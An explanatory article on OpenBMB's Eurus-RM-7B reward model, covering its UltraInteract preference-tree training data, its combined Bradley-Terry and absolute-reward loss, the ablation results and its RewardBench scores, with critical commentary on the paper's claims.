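# Eurus-RM-7B: OpenBMB's open reward model for reasoning

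## What is Eurus-RM-7B, and what data was it built from?

Eurus-RM-7B is a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, higher for better answers. It has about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and specializes in reasoning tasks in mathematics, programming and logic. OpenBMB, a non-profit lab founded by the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University's language-processing group, released it in April 2024. The same release included Eurus, a family of language models that write answers rather than score them, and UltraInteract, a dataset used to train both.

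The paper accompanying the release, *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, exists in two versions: the original (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) and a revision for ICLR, a machine-learning conference (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025). They agree on how the reward model's data was built, and the later version adds a second edition of the dataset.

### What a reward model does

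A simple program can check whether a sum is right but not whether an explanation is clear or a piece of advice is sound, so a reward model is used to judge those qualities.

A reward model has two main uses. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned raw language models into chat assistants. People compare answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The other use is reranking, or best-of-N, which doesn't change the language model. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Both uses rely on the score as a stand-in for quality, so flaws in the reward model directly affect the result.

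Most reward models learn from pairs. A pair holds one prompt and two answers, a better one (the chosen answer) and a worse one (the rejected answer). To turn pairs into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from pairwise comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a judge preferring the chosen answer y_c to the rejected answer y_r on a prompt x depends only on the gap between their scores r:

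$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs:

$$L_{BT} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is large when the network scores the rejected answer higher, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a network trained only on this loss has no meaningful zero point. Eurus-RM-7B's training loss includes a further term that pushes the scores of correct answers to reasoning problems above zero and those of incorrect answers below it.

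The standard test of a reward model also uses pairs. It measures pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Guessing gives 50%. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* calls this measure preference agreement. Pairwise accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are.

### The released model

Eurus-RM-7B began as Mistral-7B, an open language model from the French company Mistral AI. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a narrower set of examples, using 287,000 correct answers from UltraInteract and about 112,000 general conversations and instructions. They named the result Eurus-7B-SFT. To turn it into a reward model, they added a new linear layer, which takes a weighted sum of the network's internal values and outputs one score. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables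 Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) describes adding a new scoring layer to a language model as the general practice. The starting point may matter more, since Eurus-7B-SFT could already solve a fair number of the problems that the reward model would have to grade, including about a third of the test problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

OpenBMB's model card, the model's documentation page, includes a short script that shows how to score an answer. The script combines the question and answer into one text in the format of Mistral's chat model, with the question between markers that open and close the user's instruction, followed by the answer. The reward model takes this text as input and returns one score for the complete answer, not one for each step. The script does this for two answers and prints the difference between their scores.

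The card's example asks, "Sural relates to which part of the body?" The chosen answer names the swelling of muscle at the back of the leg below the knee. The rejected answer traces the path of the sural nerve, which is related but doesn't quite answer the question. The model scores the chosen answer 47.44 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies a chance of less than one in a billion billion that a judge would prefer the rejected answer. Nobody should be that sure about this pair, so the gap is a poor guide to probability even where the ranking is right.

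An earlier version of OpenBMB's card gave a score gap of 0.73 for the same pair, and 0.14 for a pair of answers about who orders martinis "shaken, not stirred". Those gaps correspond to 68% and 54%, which look far more sensible. The card gives no reason for the change. OpenBMB's *Eurus-RM-7b* history shows that the weight files now on the site come from a second upload on 6 April 2024, four days after the first. Two edits to the configuration followed on 8 April. One of these changes may have fixed an early fault, but that is a guess. Score gaps from different copies of the model may therefore not be comparable.

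The weights are on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, in three files totalling about 14 gigabytes. OpenBMB also supplies a small file of custom code, which the user's software must run to load the scoring layer. The licence is Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and modification.

### How a preference tree grows

UltraInteract takes its problems from 12 existing datasets: five in mathematics, four in coding and three in logic and multi-step question answering. Yuan and colleagues write that they selected problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper chat model of the time, failed to solve, but they cannot have applied that rule strictly to every dataset. According to their appendix, they kept every problem from most of the datasets. They count 7,474 problems from MATH, nearly all of the 7,500 in its training set, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 37.8% of MATH's test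 problems in their own evaluation.

The dataset holds a preference tree for each problem. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the structure with a problem about a classroom where x children have 7 books each, the teacher brings 8 more, and there are 78 books in all. The task is to find x.

An "actor" model, GPT-3.5 Turbo by default, breaks the problem into numbered steps and writes Python code for them. Its first attempt multiplies x by 7 before defining x. The Python interpreter returns an error, and an automatic check marks the answer wrong. GPT-4 receives the attempt and the reference answer, and writes in its critique that the reasoning was accurate but the code was wrong because it didn't define x. The actor gets the error message and the critique and tries again. This time it sets up the equation 7x + 8 = 78, computes (78 − 8) / 7 and gets 10. The answer passes the check, and this path ends.

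A tree extends this single path by including two attempts at every turn, one correct and one incorrect. The correct attempt ends its branch, while the incorrect one continues into the next turn, where the actor works from the feedback and there is again one correct and one incorrect attempt. This continues for up to five turns. A pair from the third turn therefore contains the problem, two failed attempts with the feedback on each, and two candidate third attempts, one correct and one incorrect. Older preference datasets, such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations, contain pairs of answers only for the last turn.

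Most trees are shallow. Of the 72,583 paths with this kind of interaction in the published statistics, just over half stop after one turn, and about a fifth reach the five-turn limit.

### Where the right and wrong answers came from

Incorrect attempts are easy to generate, so the bottleneck was collecting correct ones. On some problems, even GPT-4 had a success rate near zero across a hundred tries. Yuan and colleagues sampled 20 attempts per problem and kept a correct one at random. If none were correct, they repeated the sampling up to three times with stronger and more expensive models, ending with GPT-4 Turbo.

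For the problems that survived all of that, they handed GPT-3.5 Turbo the solution. What it saw depended on the task:

- In coding it received the full reference program, and its job was to add step marks and explanations or to tidy the code.
- In mathematics without tools it received the worked solution with the answer numbers masked, so that it could not simply copy the result past the check.
- In mathematics with Python, the authors first translated the written solution into code. The actor then planned around that code or reorganised it into reusable functions.

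This last resort requires a worked solution, not just an answer, so it was available only for GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, MathQA and the two sets of competitive programming problems. Where a hard problem had several reference solutions, the authors also sampled extra correct attempts to cover them all, and matched these with incorrect ones. In coding, 78,634 of the 96,740 pairs come from just 8,495 problems that the statistics list as having no multi-turn interaction. Across all subjects, such problems supply 104,475 of the 220,000 pairs, although the paper calls the whole set "multi-turn trajectory pairs".

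The incorrect attempts came from different models. For diversity, the researchers randomly picked one of four open models, two from Mistral AI and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to produce an incorrect attempt for each correct one. They also discarded attempts that failed Python's syntax check, to keep the reward model from relying on surface cues. This removes one cue but leaves a bigger one. If OpenAI's models wrote most of the correct attempts and other models wrote the incorrect ones, the reward model could lower its loss partly by recognising GPT's style. The paper reports no test of this.

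### Checks in place of human labels

Reward models for conversation learn from opinions, because an open-ended question has many good answers and people disagree about them. Answers to problems with known solutions can be checked instead, so Yuan and colleagues limited their preference pairs to datasets with reference answers or test cases. They labeled an attempt as chosen if it passed the check and rejected if it failed. This is cheaper than paying annotators and avoids the errors of a language model acting as judge. Part of TACO, a programming dataset, lacked test cases, so GPT-4 wrote 12 test inputs per problem and the researchers ran the reference program to get the correct outputs. Magicoder-Evol-Instruct, another coding dataset, had neither tests nor reference answers. GPT-4 Turbo judged answers to its problems for the fine-tuning data, but the researchers did not trust those judgments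 enough to build preference pairs from them.

A check on the final answer can pass an attempt that reached the right number by bad reasoning, or fail one that is right but in the wrong notation. The second error seems to have occurred in the sample pair that Yuan and colleagues print. The task is to simplify (−3 − 2i) − (1 + 4i), and the chosen attempt gives the correct answer, −4 − 6i. The rejected attempt makes a sign error in one line, but its last line is −3 − 1 − 2j − 4j. Python, which writes the imaginary unit as j, evaluates this to −4 − 6j, which is also correct. A check that compares text character by character would fail it, though the paper does not explain the label. One pair is not enough to estimate an error rate.

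To keep test data out of the training data, they also removed any problem that shared eight consecutive words or symbols with a test set for the same kind of task. They found no overlap with LeetCode, their hardest coding test.

### The training mix

UltraInteract supplies a little over half of the roughly 803,000 pairs that Yuan and colleagues used for the reward model.

| Source | Pairs | What a pair contrasts |
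|---|---|---|
| UltraInteract, original pairs | 220K | A correct and an incorrect attempt at the same turn |
| UltraInteract, added pairs | 240K | A correct and an incorrect attempt from different turns |
| UltraFeedback | 340K | A higher-rated and a lower-rated answer to a general prompt |
| UltraSafety | 3K | Two answers to a safety-related prompt, one pair per prompt |

Within the original 220K, mathematics accounts for about 52% of the pairs, coding for 44% and logic for only 4%.

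UltraFeedback, an earlier OpenBMB dataset, relies on opinions about the answers, which UltraInteract avoids. According to SourcePulse's *UltraFeedback* page, it has 64,000 prompts and 256,000 answers from 17 language models, and GPT-4 rated each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each prompt's four answers can form six pairs, so 64,000 prompts can yield 340,000 pairs. About two-fifths of the reward model's training pairs therefore depend on GPT-4's opinion, without any check.

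The 240K added pairs reuse attempts already in the trees. A tree three turns deep holds three correct and three incorrect attempts, which can form nine correct-incorrect pairs. Three of these join attempts from the same turn and are already among the 220K, and the other six are new. To keep the network from memorizing the training problems, Yuan and colleagues used only problems with at most ten possible pairs, which rules out trees of four or five turns. They then drew at most nine pairs per problem and used no attempt more than three times.

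Taken literally, this recipe would give about 53,000 new pairs, well short of 240K, based on the published counts of 12,199 two-turn paths and 4,756 three-turn paths. Attempts may also have been matched across several solutions to the same problem, but the appendix does not make this clear.

### What is open, and the dependence on GPT models

OpenBMB's *Eurus* collection on Hugging Face includes the reward model's weights, the 220K pairs and the correct answers used for fine-tuning. UltraFeedback and UltraSafety are also public. The collection has no separate file for the 240K added pairs, so anyone rebuilding Eurus-RM-7B would have to regenerate them from a description that isn't fully consistent.

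The training code is also missing. The European Open Source AI Index's *Eurus* entry, updated in March 2026, assesses Eurux-8x22B, a much larger answering model from the same project, but its remarks on what the two models share also apply to Eurus-RM-7B. According to the entry, the paper describes the data mixture clearly, the only code in the project's repository is for evaluation, and Mistral has disclosed nothing about the training data of its base models. Eurus-RM-7B is therefore open in that its weights, most of its data and a written recipe are available. That was more open than usual for a reward model in 2024, but it isn't enough to reproduce the model fully.

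Another limitation is that UltraInteract depended largely on GPT models. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this in the conference version of their paper and write that it raises concerns about licence terms and cost. They responded with UltraInteract-v2, in which open models wrote everything that GPT models had written before. Meta's Llama models produced 57% of the answers in its preference data, the Eurus models produced 28%, and DeepSeek's models were among those that produced the rest. UltraInteract-v2 covers only mathematics and coding, with about 57,000 problems and 217,000 pairs.

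To test v2, they retrained Llama-3-Eurus-8B, an answering model built on Meta's Llama-3-8B. With KTO, a method that trains a model directly on good and bad answers, its average over 12 tests rose from 49.4 on the original data to 51.4 on v2, and to 52.2 on both together. Meta's own chat version of Llama-3-8B scored 50.7. With NCA, a related method, switching to v2 made almost no difference (49.6 against 49.7). These results make it plausible that such a project can do without proprietary models, but they don't isolate the effect of leaving GPT out. Some of the open models behind v2, such as Llama-3.1-70B, were newer and stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and v2 also contains more correct answers (410,000 against 287,000).

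As of May 2026, OpenBMB's Eurus collection did not include v2. The published v2 experiments cover only the Llama-3 answering model, and Yuan and colleagues report no reward model trained on the new data. It is therefore still untested whether Eurus-RM-7B could have done as well without GPT-written answers.

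## How was it trained, and what did each ingredient contribute?

Yuan and colleagues based Eurus-RM-7B's training loss on their proposed explanation for a poor result with the answering models. They had trained Eurus-7B-SFT further on preference pairs, using the original UltraInteract pairs and all of UltraFeedback, and compared three methods. Two improved the model, but DPO, the best established of the three, made it worse.

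### Why DPO fell behind

None of the three methods needs a separate reward model. They compute a reward from the answering model itself, by comparing how likely it is to write an answer now with how likely it was before this training:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β is a constant, set to 0.1 in these runs. Every reward starts at zero and becomes positive if the model grows more likely to write the answer, or negative if it grows less likely.

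DPO (direct preference optimization) puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss, so only the gap between the chosen and rejected answers counts. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the pairs with single answers labeled desirable or undesirable, and pushes the rewards of desirable answers above a shared reference point and those of undesirable answers below it. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes NCA, which determines the reward's absolute level by training the model to tell whether a single answer came from an ideally improved model or from the starting one.

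The conference version of the Eurus paper gives results for two answering models:

| Method | Eurus-7B: final reward on chosen answers | Eurus-7B: average of 12 tests | Llama-3-Eurus-8B: final reward on chosen answers | Llama-3-Eurus-8B: average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 46.5 | 0 | 46.6 |
| DPO | -1.26 | 44.5 | -2.7 | 42.4 |
| KTO | 0.4 | 48.8 | 1.07 | 49.4 |
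| NCA | 0.16 | 48.1 | 0.33 | 49.6 |

With β at 0.1, a reward of -1.26 means that Eurus-7B had become about 300,000 times less likely to write a typical chosen answer. Spread over an answer of 300 tokens (word fragments), that is a drop of only about 4% per token. DPO lowered the rewards of rejected answers even more, so its loss kept falling.

DPO lowered Eurus-7B's score on LeetCode programming problems from 20.0 to 8.3 but raised its success in multi-turn mathematics from 28.4 to 32.4. DPO training failed on a 70-billion-parameter Eurus model from April 2024 because the rewards fell without limit.

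Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of acceptable answers. A request for advice has many good answers, so a model that becomes less likely to write one of them can write another. A mathematics problem has few correct solutions and a huge number of wrong ones, so a model that becomes less likely to write a correct solution will probably become more likely to write a wrong one. They conclude that training for reasoning should raise the rewards of correct answers as well as widen the gap between correct and wrong ones. They note in support that the three Eurus-7B models rank in the same order by final reward as by test average.

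### How well the explanation holds up

Three methods can be ranked in only six orders, so their rankings by reward and by performance would match by chance one time in six. The rankings differ on Llama-3-Eurus-8B, where NCA slightly outperforms KTO with less than a third of KTO's reward.

Part of the reason is that NCA's rewards are low by design. Chen and colleagues give its loss for one pair as

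$$-\log\sigma(r_c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-r_c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-r_r)$$

where r_c and r_r are the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. The first two terms pull the chosen reward in opposite directions and balance at log 2, or about 0.69. KTO's loss has no such balance point. Comparing NCA's rewards with KTO's therefore reveals little about how well either model learned, which leaves one real contrast: DPO, with its falling rewards, against the other two.

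That contrast depends on the data. When Yuan and colleagues split the preference trees into separate single-turn pairs, DPO raised Llama-3-Eurus-8B's score from 46.6 to 47.1, whereas DPO on the multi-turn trees had lowered it to 42.4. The same change lowered the KTO and NCA scores by about a point each. On a mix of UltraInteract and its second version, DPO improved on its starting model (51.0 against 50.6) and narrowly beat NCA (50.8). They publish no reward curves for these runs. Rising chosen rewards would support the explanation, but it would be weakened if they also fell here.

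The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also complicates the comparison. All three methods ran at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Ethayarajh and colleagues give this as DPO's default for models of about this size, and find that KTO usually works best at two to ten times DPO's rate. The shared setting therefore probably favoured DPO, which makes KTO's win more convincing. But Ethayarajh and colleagues also warn that too high a rate makes the rewards of good and bad answers fall together, as happened under DPO. A DPO run at a lower rate would have helped to show whether the learning rate caused this.

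Chen and colleagues ran a second comparison on UltraInteract and averaged the scores from eight reasoning tests. A larger Mistral model, already fine-tuned on UltraInteract's correct answers, fell from 56.3 to 50.1 under DPO and rose to 57.9 under NCA. A 7B model without that fine-tuning rose from 24.5 to 25.5 under DPO and to 35.7 under NCA. The probability of chosen answers also fell under DPO and rose under NCA. This is useful support, though not independent, because Lifan Yuan and Ganqu Cui of the Eurus project are co-authors.

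Later work supports the half of the explanation that concerns reasoning. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the fall in a chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and lists the Eurus result among earlier sightings of the harmful kind. It argues that almost any displacement does harm where only a few answers are correct. Yuan and colleagues call falling rewards "a non-issue" where many answers are valid, but *Unintentional Unalignment* demonstrates serious harm in such settings too, including to safety training.

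The same work traces displacement to pairs whose two answers the model represents similarly, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several other papers that attribute it to similar answers. Two attempts at one mathematics problem share much of their content, so training on UltraInteract may be especially prone to displacement, although nobody seems to have measured this. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) examines a form of DPO with an added term that keeps the probability of the chosen answers from falling, and still finds losses on tasks outside the training target.

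I think the weakest step is the next one, from answering models to a reward model.

In DPO, a falling reward for a correct answer means the model has become less likely to write it. A separate reward model doesn't generate answers, and adding the same amount to all its scores doesn't change how it ranks them. The argument about scarce correct answers therefore doesn't directly apply, and the case for absolute scores in Eurus-RM-7B depends on experiments with that model.

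### The loss

For each UltraInteract pair, Yuan and colleagues add an absolute-reward term, L_DR, to the standard Bradley-Terry loss, L_BT:

$$L = \underbrace{-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)}_{L_{BT}} \; \underbrace{-\log\sigma(r_c) - \log\sigma(-r_r)}_{L_{DR}}$$

From here on, r_c and r_r are the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. L_DR is an ordinary classification loss that treats σ(r) as the estimated probability that an answer is correct, with the chosen answer labeled correct and the rejected one incorrect. It penalizes errors on each answer separately, so it would work without pairs. It closely resembles NCA's loss, but it omits the term that pulls the chosen answer's score down and doubles the weight on the rejected answer.

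Three pairs of scores with the same gap of 2 show what the extra term does:

| Chosen score | Rejected score | L_BT | L_DR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.127 | 3.06 | 3.18 |
| 1 | -1 | 0.127 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| -3 | -5 | 0.127 | 3.06 | 3.18 |

L_BT is the same in every row. L_DR is large in the first row because the incorrect answer scores 3, and in the last row because the correct answer scores -3. The slopes of the two terms determine how strongly training pushes on each score. When the correct answer scores 5 and the incorrect one scores 3, L_BT pushes the scores apart with a slope of only 0.12, while L_DR pushes the incorrect answer's score down with a slope of 0.95. The two terms overlap, since a model that scores correct answers above zero and incorrect ones below zero has already ranked them.

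Training on the UltraFeedback and UltraSafety pairs uses only L_BT. In conversation, a rejected answer may be good but worse than the chosen one, so a reward of zero has no natural meaning.

Training consisted of one pass over the data. The learning rate rose to a peak of 10⁻⁵ during the first tenth of the run, then fell along a cosine curve. L_BT and L_DR had equal weight. The published settings don't include the batch size, so anyone repeating the run would have to guess it.

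Yuan and colleagues plotted the average scores during training. With L_BT alone, the chosen answers' scores were unstable and the rejected answers' scores were mostly positive. With L_DR, alone or combined with L_BT, chosen scores stayed positive and rejected scores went negative, as the formula for L_DR implies. To test whether L_DR also made the model better at judging answers, they removed ingredients and retrained it.

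### What each part of the loss contributed

The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent from the conference version of the paper. RewardBench has four sections, and AutoJ and MT-Bench measure agreement with human judges. The RewardBench numbers are the same in both versions, but the AutoJ and MT-Bench numbers differ.

| Training run | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | AutoJ | MT-Bench |
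|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Eurus-RM-7B | 96.5 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 82.4 | 80.7 | 79.4 |
| Without L_DR | 96.4 | 59.9 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 80.7 | 79.3 |
| Without L_BT | 96.8 | 58.5 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 80.8 | 81.9 | 79.6 |
| Without UltraSafety | 96.5 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 81.7 | 78.0 | 81.8 | 79.2 |
| Without UltraFeedback and UltraSafety | 95.1 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 73.4 | 73.3 | 72.8 | 73.0 |

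The paper swaps the last two RewardBench averages, printing them as 73.3 and 78.0. The section scores show that the order given here is correct.

Removing L_DR lowers the Reasoning score by 9.5 points and Chat-Hard by 5.4, and makes almost no difference on AutoJ or MT-Bench. This is the best evidence for the new term. Removing L_BT lowers Reasoning less (2.8 points) and Chat-Hard more (6.8), while Safety, AutoJ and MT-Bench rise slightly. It isn't clear how the conversation pairs were used in that run, since L_BT is normally their only loss.

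The gain from L_DR may also come from the extra weight it gives reasoning data, since with L_DR each reasoning pair contributes three terms to the loss and each conversation pair contributes one. Training with L_BT alone and counting each reasoning pair two or three times would show how much the weighting matters, but Yuan and colleagues report no such run.

OpenBMB tested L_DR on conversation data by training on UltraFeedback alone, with one pair per prompt. Adding the term lowered all four RewardBench scores: Chat from 94.5 to 92.8, Chat-Hard from 44.1 to 36.0, Safety from 52.9 to 43.0 and Reasoning from 56.5 to 45.6. OpenBMB concludes that absolute scores matter less in conversation, but drops of around ten points suggest that the term does harm there. A likely reason is that the labels are contradictory. An answer that GPT-4 rated 8 out of 10 counts as wrong if its partner got a 9, while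 an answer rated 6 counts as right if its partner got a 5. The result supports the decision to reserve L_DR for answers that a program had checked.

The benefit mostly disappears in reranking. These are the percentages of problems solved when each version chose among 16 answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, with identical numbers in both versions of the paper:

| Training run | HumanEval (coding) | MBPP (coding) | GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) |
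|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Eurus-RM-7B | 47.0 | 43.9 | 57.3 | 17.3 |
| Without L_DR | 50.0 | 42.1 | 56.3 | 16.9 |
| Without L_BT | 48.2 | 40.1 | 57.8 | 17.1 |
| Without UltraSafety | 50.6 | 42.9 | 58.7 | 17.5 |
| Without UltraFeedback and UltraSafety | 46.3 | 35.3 | 57.2 | 17.4 |

Adding L_DR raises the score by 1.8 points on MBPP, 1.0 on GSM8K and 0.4 on MATH, but lowers it by 3.0 on HumanEval. The average over the four tests is 41.4 with L_DR and 41.3 without it. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the three-point drop amounts to five answers and could be chance, but the gains on the other tests are also small. Yuan and colleagues write that both terms of the training loss help on every test except HumanEval. This is too strong for L_BT, since the GSM8K score rises slightly when they remove it.

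### What each dataset contributed

UltraSafety makes up less than half a percent of the training pairs, but it raises the Safety score from 67.7 to 80.7. It also makes the model worse at reranking 16 answers on HumanEval (by 3.6 points), GSM8K (1.4) and MATH (0.2), though better on MBPP (1.0). Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that modelling safety hurts reranking.

Adding UltraSafety also coincides with a 5.3-point gain on RewardBench's Reasoning section, though 3,000 pairs about safety seem unlikely to teach a model to grade mathematics and code. The gain could be due to chance, since retraining with the data in a different random order can shift such scores, and the tables appear to show a single run for each setting. If chance can move Reasoning by five points, L_DR's 9.5-point gain is still probably real, but its size is uncertain.

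UltraFeedback's content is conversational, but it also helps the model judge reasoning. Removing it lowers accuracy by 8.3 points on Reasoning, 9.0 on AutoJ and 6.2 on MT-Bench (last two rows of the accuracy table). In reranking, removing it lowers MBPP by 7.6 points and HumanEval by 4.3 but barely changes MATH. A model trained only on reasoning problems, without the two older datasets, scores 73.4 on Reasoning, well below the full mix.

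UltraInteract's contribution is harder to determine because no run keeps the full UltraFeedback and UltraSafety data while leaving UltraInteract out. The closest is the UltraFeedback-only run with L_BT, which scored 56.5 on Reasoning. The gap between that score and 87.0 suggests a large contribution, but the UltraFeedback-only run used one pair per prompt, or roughly 64,000 pairs instead of 340,000, and had no safety data. There is also no ablation of the 240,000 added UltraInteract pairs, which make up nearly a third of the whole mix.

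## How accurately does it pick the better answer?

Eurus-RM-7B picks the better answer in a little over four out of five pairs on RewardBench, the best-known test of reward models in 2024. The Eurus team and the benchmark's makers measured this separately and got nearly the same result. The model rarely misses an obviously better chat answer, but it does little better than guessing when it has to choose between an answer that follows the instructions and a well-written answer to a slightly different question.

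### How RewardBench works

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues built the benchmark mostly from existing test sets and describe it in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024). It has four sections and nearly 3,000 prompts, each with one pair of answers, and measures how often a reward model scores the better answer higher.

| Section | Pairs | What the pairs contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong and a weak model's answers, or answers that GPT-4 rated far apart |
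| Chat-Hard | 456 | Answers of similar quality, and trick pairs whose rejected answer often fits a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal and a harmful answer, or a helpful answer and a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working and buggy code, or a correct and a flawed mathematical solution |

The prompt for one pair in the Chat section asks how often "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in a paragraph about the Amazon, with the results sorted by frequency. The chosen answer gives 2, 2 and 1, and the rejected answer gives 1, 2 and 1. Both are wrong, since "Amazon" appears seven times. The label is defensible because the chosen answer is slightly closer and correctly sorted, but a reward model gets credit here for preferring the less wrong answer.

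The label came from GPT-4, which had rated the chosen answer 9 out of 10 and the rejected one between 2 and 5. Lambert and colleagues then checked the pairs by hand and removed about a tenth of the answers from this source. They kept this pair, even though their instructions to checkers list both answers being wrong as a common reason for removal.

Every pair in a section counts equally, except in Reasoning, where mathematics and code each make up half the score although code supplies more than two-thirds of the pairs. The overall score also includes four older test sets, at half weight:

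$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat-Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Older sets}}{4.5}$$

Because only the ranking counts, RewardBench can't show whether L_DR gave Eurus-RM-7B's scores a meaningful zero point.

### The scores

The table compares Eurus-RM-7B with two other open reward models. Starling-RM-34B is about five times as large, and UltraRM-13B is an earlier OpenBMB model trained on UltraFeedback. The figures from Yuan and colleagues are the same in both versions of their paper. The four-section averages in the Lambert rows can be calculated from the section scores.

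| Model and source | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average of four | Older sets | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B, Yuan and colleagues | 96.5 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 82.4 | – | – |
| Eurus-RM-7B, Lambert and colleagues | 98.0 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 86.3 | 82.8 | 71.7 | 81.6 |
| Starling-RM-34B, Yuan and colleagues | 96.9 | 59.0 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 84.0 | – | – |
| Starling-RM-34B, Lambert and colleagues | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 82.7 | 71.4 | 81.4 |
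| UltraRM-13B, Yuan and colleagues | 96.1 | 55.3 | 45.8 | 82.0 | 69.8 | – | – |
| UltraRM-13B, Lambert and colleagues | 96.4 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 72.9 | 68.2 |

The two teams' scores for Eurus-RM-7B differ by at most 1.5 points in any section. The benchmark team's overall score of 81.6 is lower than the Eurus paper's 82.4 only because the benchmark team includes the older sets. On the four shared sections, the benchmark team's average is slightly higher.

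The other models' scores changed more. Yuan and colleagues copied most of them from earlier publications, and the Reasoning scores seem to follow an older formula in which mathematics was one of seven equally weighted subsets. That formula gives 74.5 for Starling-RM-7B and 60.2 for PairRM, another small reward model, when applied to the benchmark team's June 2024 subset scores. These are close to the Eurus paper's 74.6 and 60.0, whereas the newer formula gives 58.0 and 49.0. Eurus-RM-7B's 87.0 fits the newer formula, and the older one would have given it about 91. The paper's comparison therefore probably put its own model at a slight disadvantage. UltraRM-13B's 82.0 fits neither formula, so the difference in formulas can't explain every score.

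Yuan and colleagues reasonably left out the older sets because many competing models had trained on data from the same sources, which Lambert and colleagues confirm for UltraRM-13B and PairRM. The older sets are also noisy. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy for some earlier human-preference test sets at 60 to 70%, because the people who labeled them often disagreed. Eurus-RM-7B gets 66.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, 64.7% on preferences from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, 67.2% on OpenAI's summaries and 88.2% on a small Anthropic set about helpful, honest and harmless answers, for an average of 71.7%. The benchmark paper also gives an average of 70.4%, but that includes three further sets that don't count towards the score.

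In the June 2024 results, Eurus-RM-7B ranked fourth among open models and eighth in the full list, which also included closed models such as GPT-4 that act as judges by outputting their choice of answer. The three open models ahead of it all build on Meta's Llama 3, which came out about two weeks after Eurus. The best of them, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0 overall and 97.3 on Reasoning. Eurus-RM-7B was strong for its size when it appeared, but models of similar size overtook it within a few months.

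The benchmark team also tested Eurus-7B-KTO, an answering model from the same project, as if it were a reward model. It scored 68.3 overall and 74.7 on Reasoning. Eurus-7B-KTO and Eurus-RM-7B both started from Eurus-7B-SFT and shared much of their preference data, so training a separate scoring model appears to have been worthwhile. However, Eurus-RM-7B was also trained on extra pairs and safety data.

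### What the Reasoning score measures

The Reasoning section's code and mathematics halves test different things. The code half pairs working and buggy solutions to 164 programming problems in six languages. The two versions often differ by only one or two tokens, so writing style is almost no help in telling which one works. The mathematics half has 447 pairs, each with a reference solution and a flawed one from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.

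| Model | Mathematics | Code, average of six languages | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 79.9 | 92.8 | 86.3 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 85.2 | 91.7 | 88.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 60.2 | 93.8 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 67.3 | 98.1 | 82.7 |
| OpenAssistant's 1.4B reward model | 95.1 | 60.0 | 77.5 |

Eurus-RM-7B is good at spotting bugs, with scores from 89.0% in Rust to 94.5% in Go. But RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model of the same size, averages a point higher, so Eurus-RM-7B's nine-point lead over it on Reasoning comes entirely from mathematics.

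The mathematics half is the weaker evidence. OpenAssistant's model has only 1.4 billion parameters and is not far above guessing on code, yet it gets 95.1% on mathematics and beats GPT-4 Turbo by almost 28 points. Such a small model is more likely to be telling the reference solutions from the machine-written ones by their style than checking competition mathematics that well. Another small model gets only 4.3%, which takes a consistent preference for the wrong style. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that formats in the reasoning data may contain such misleading cues.

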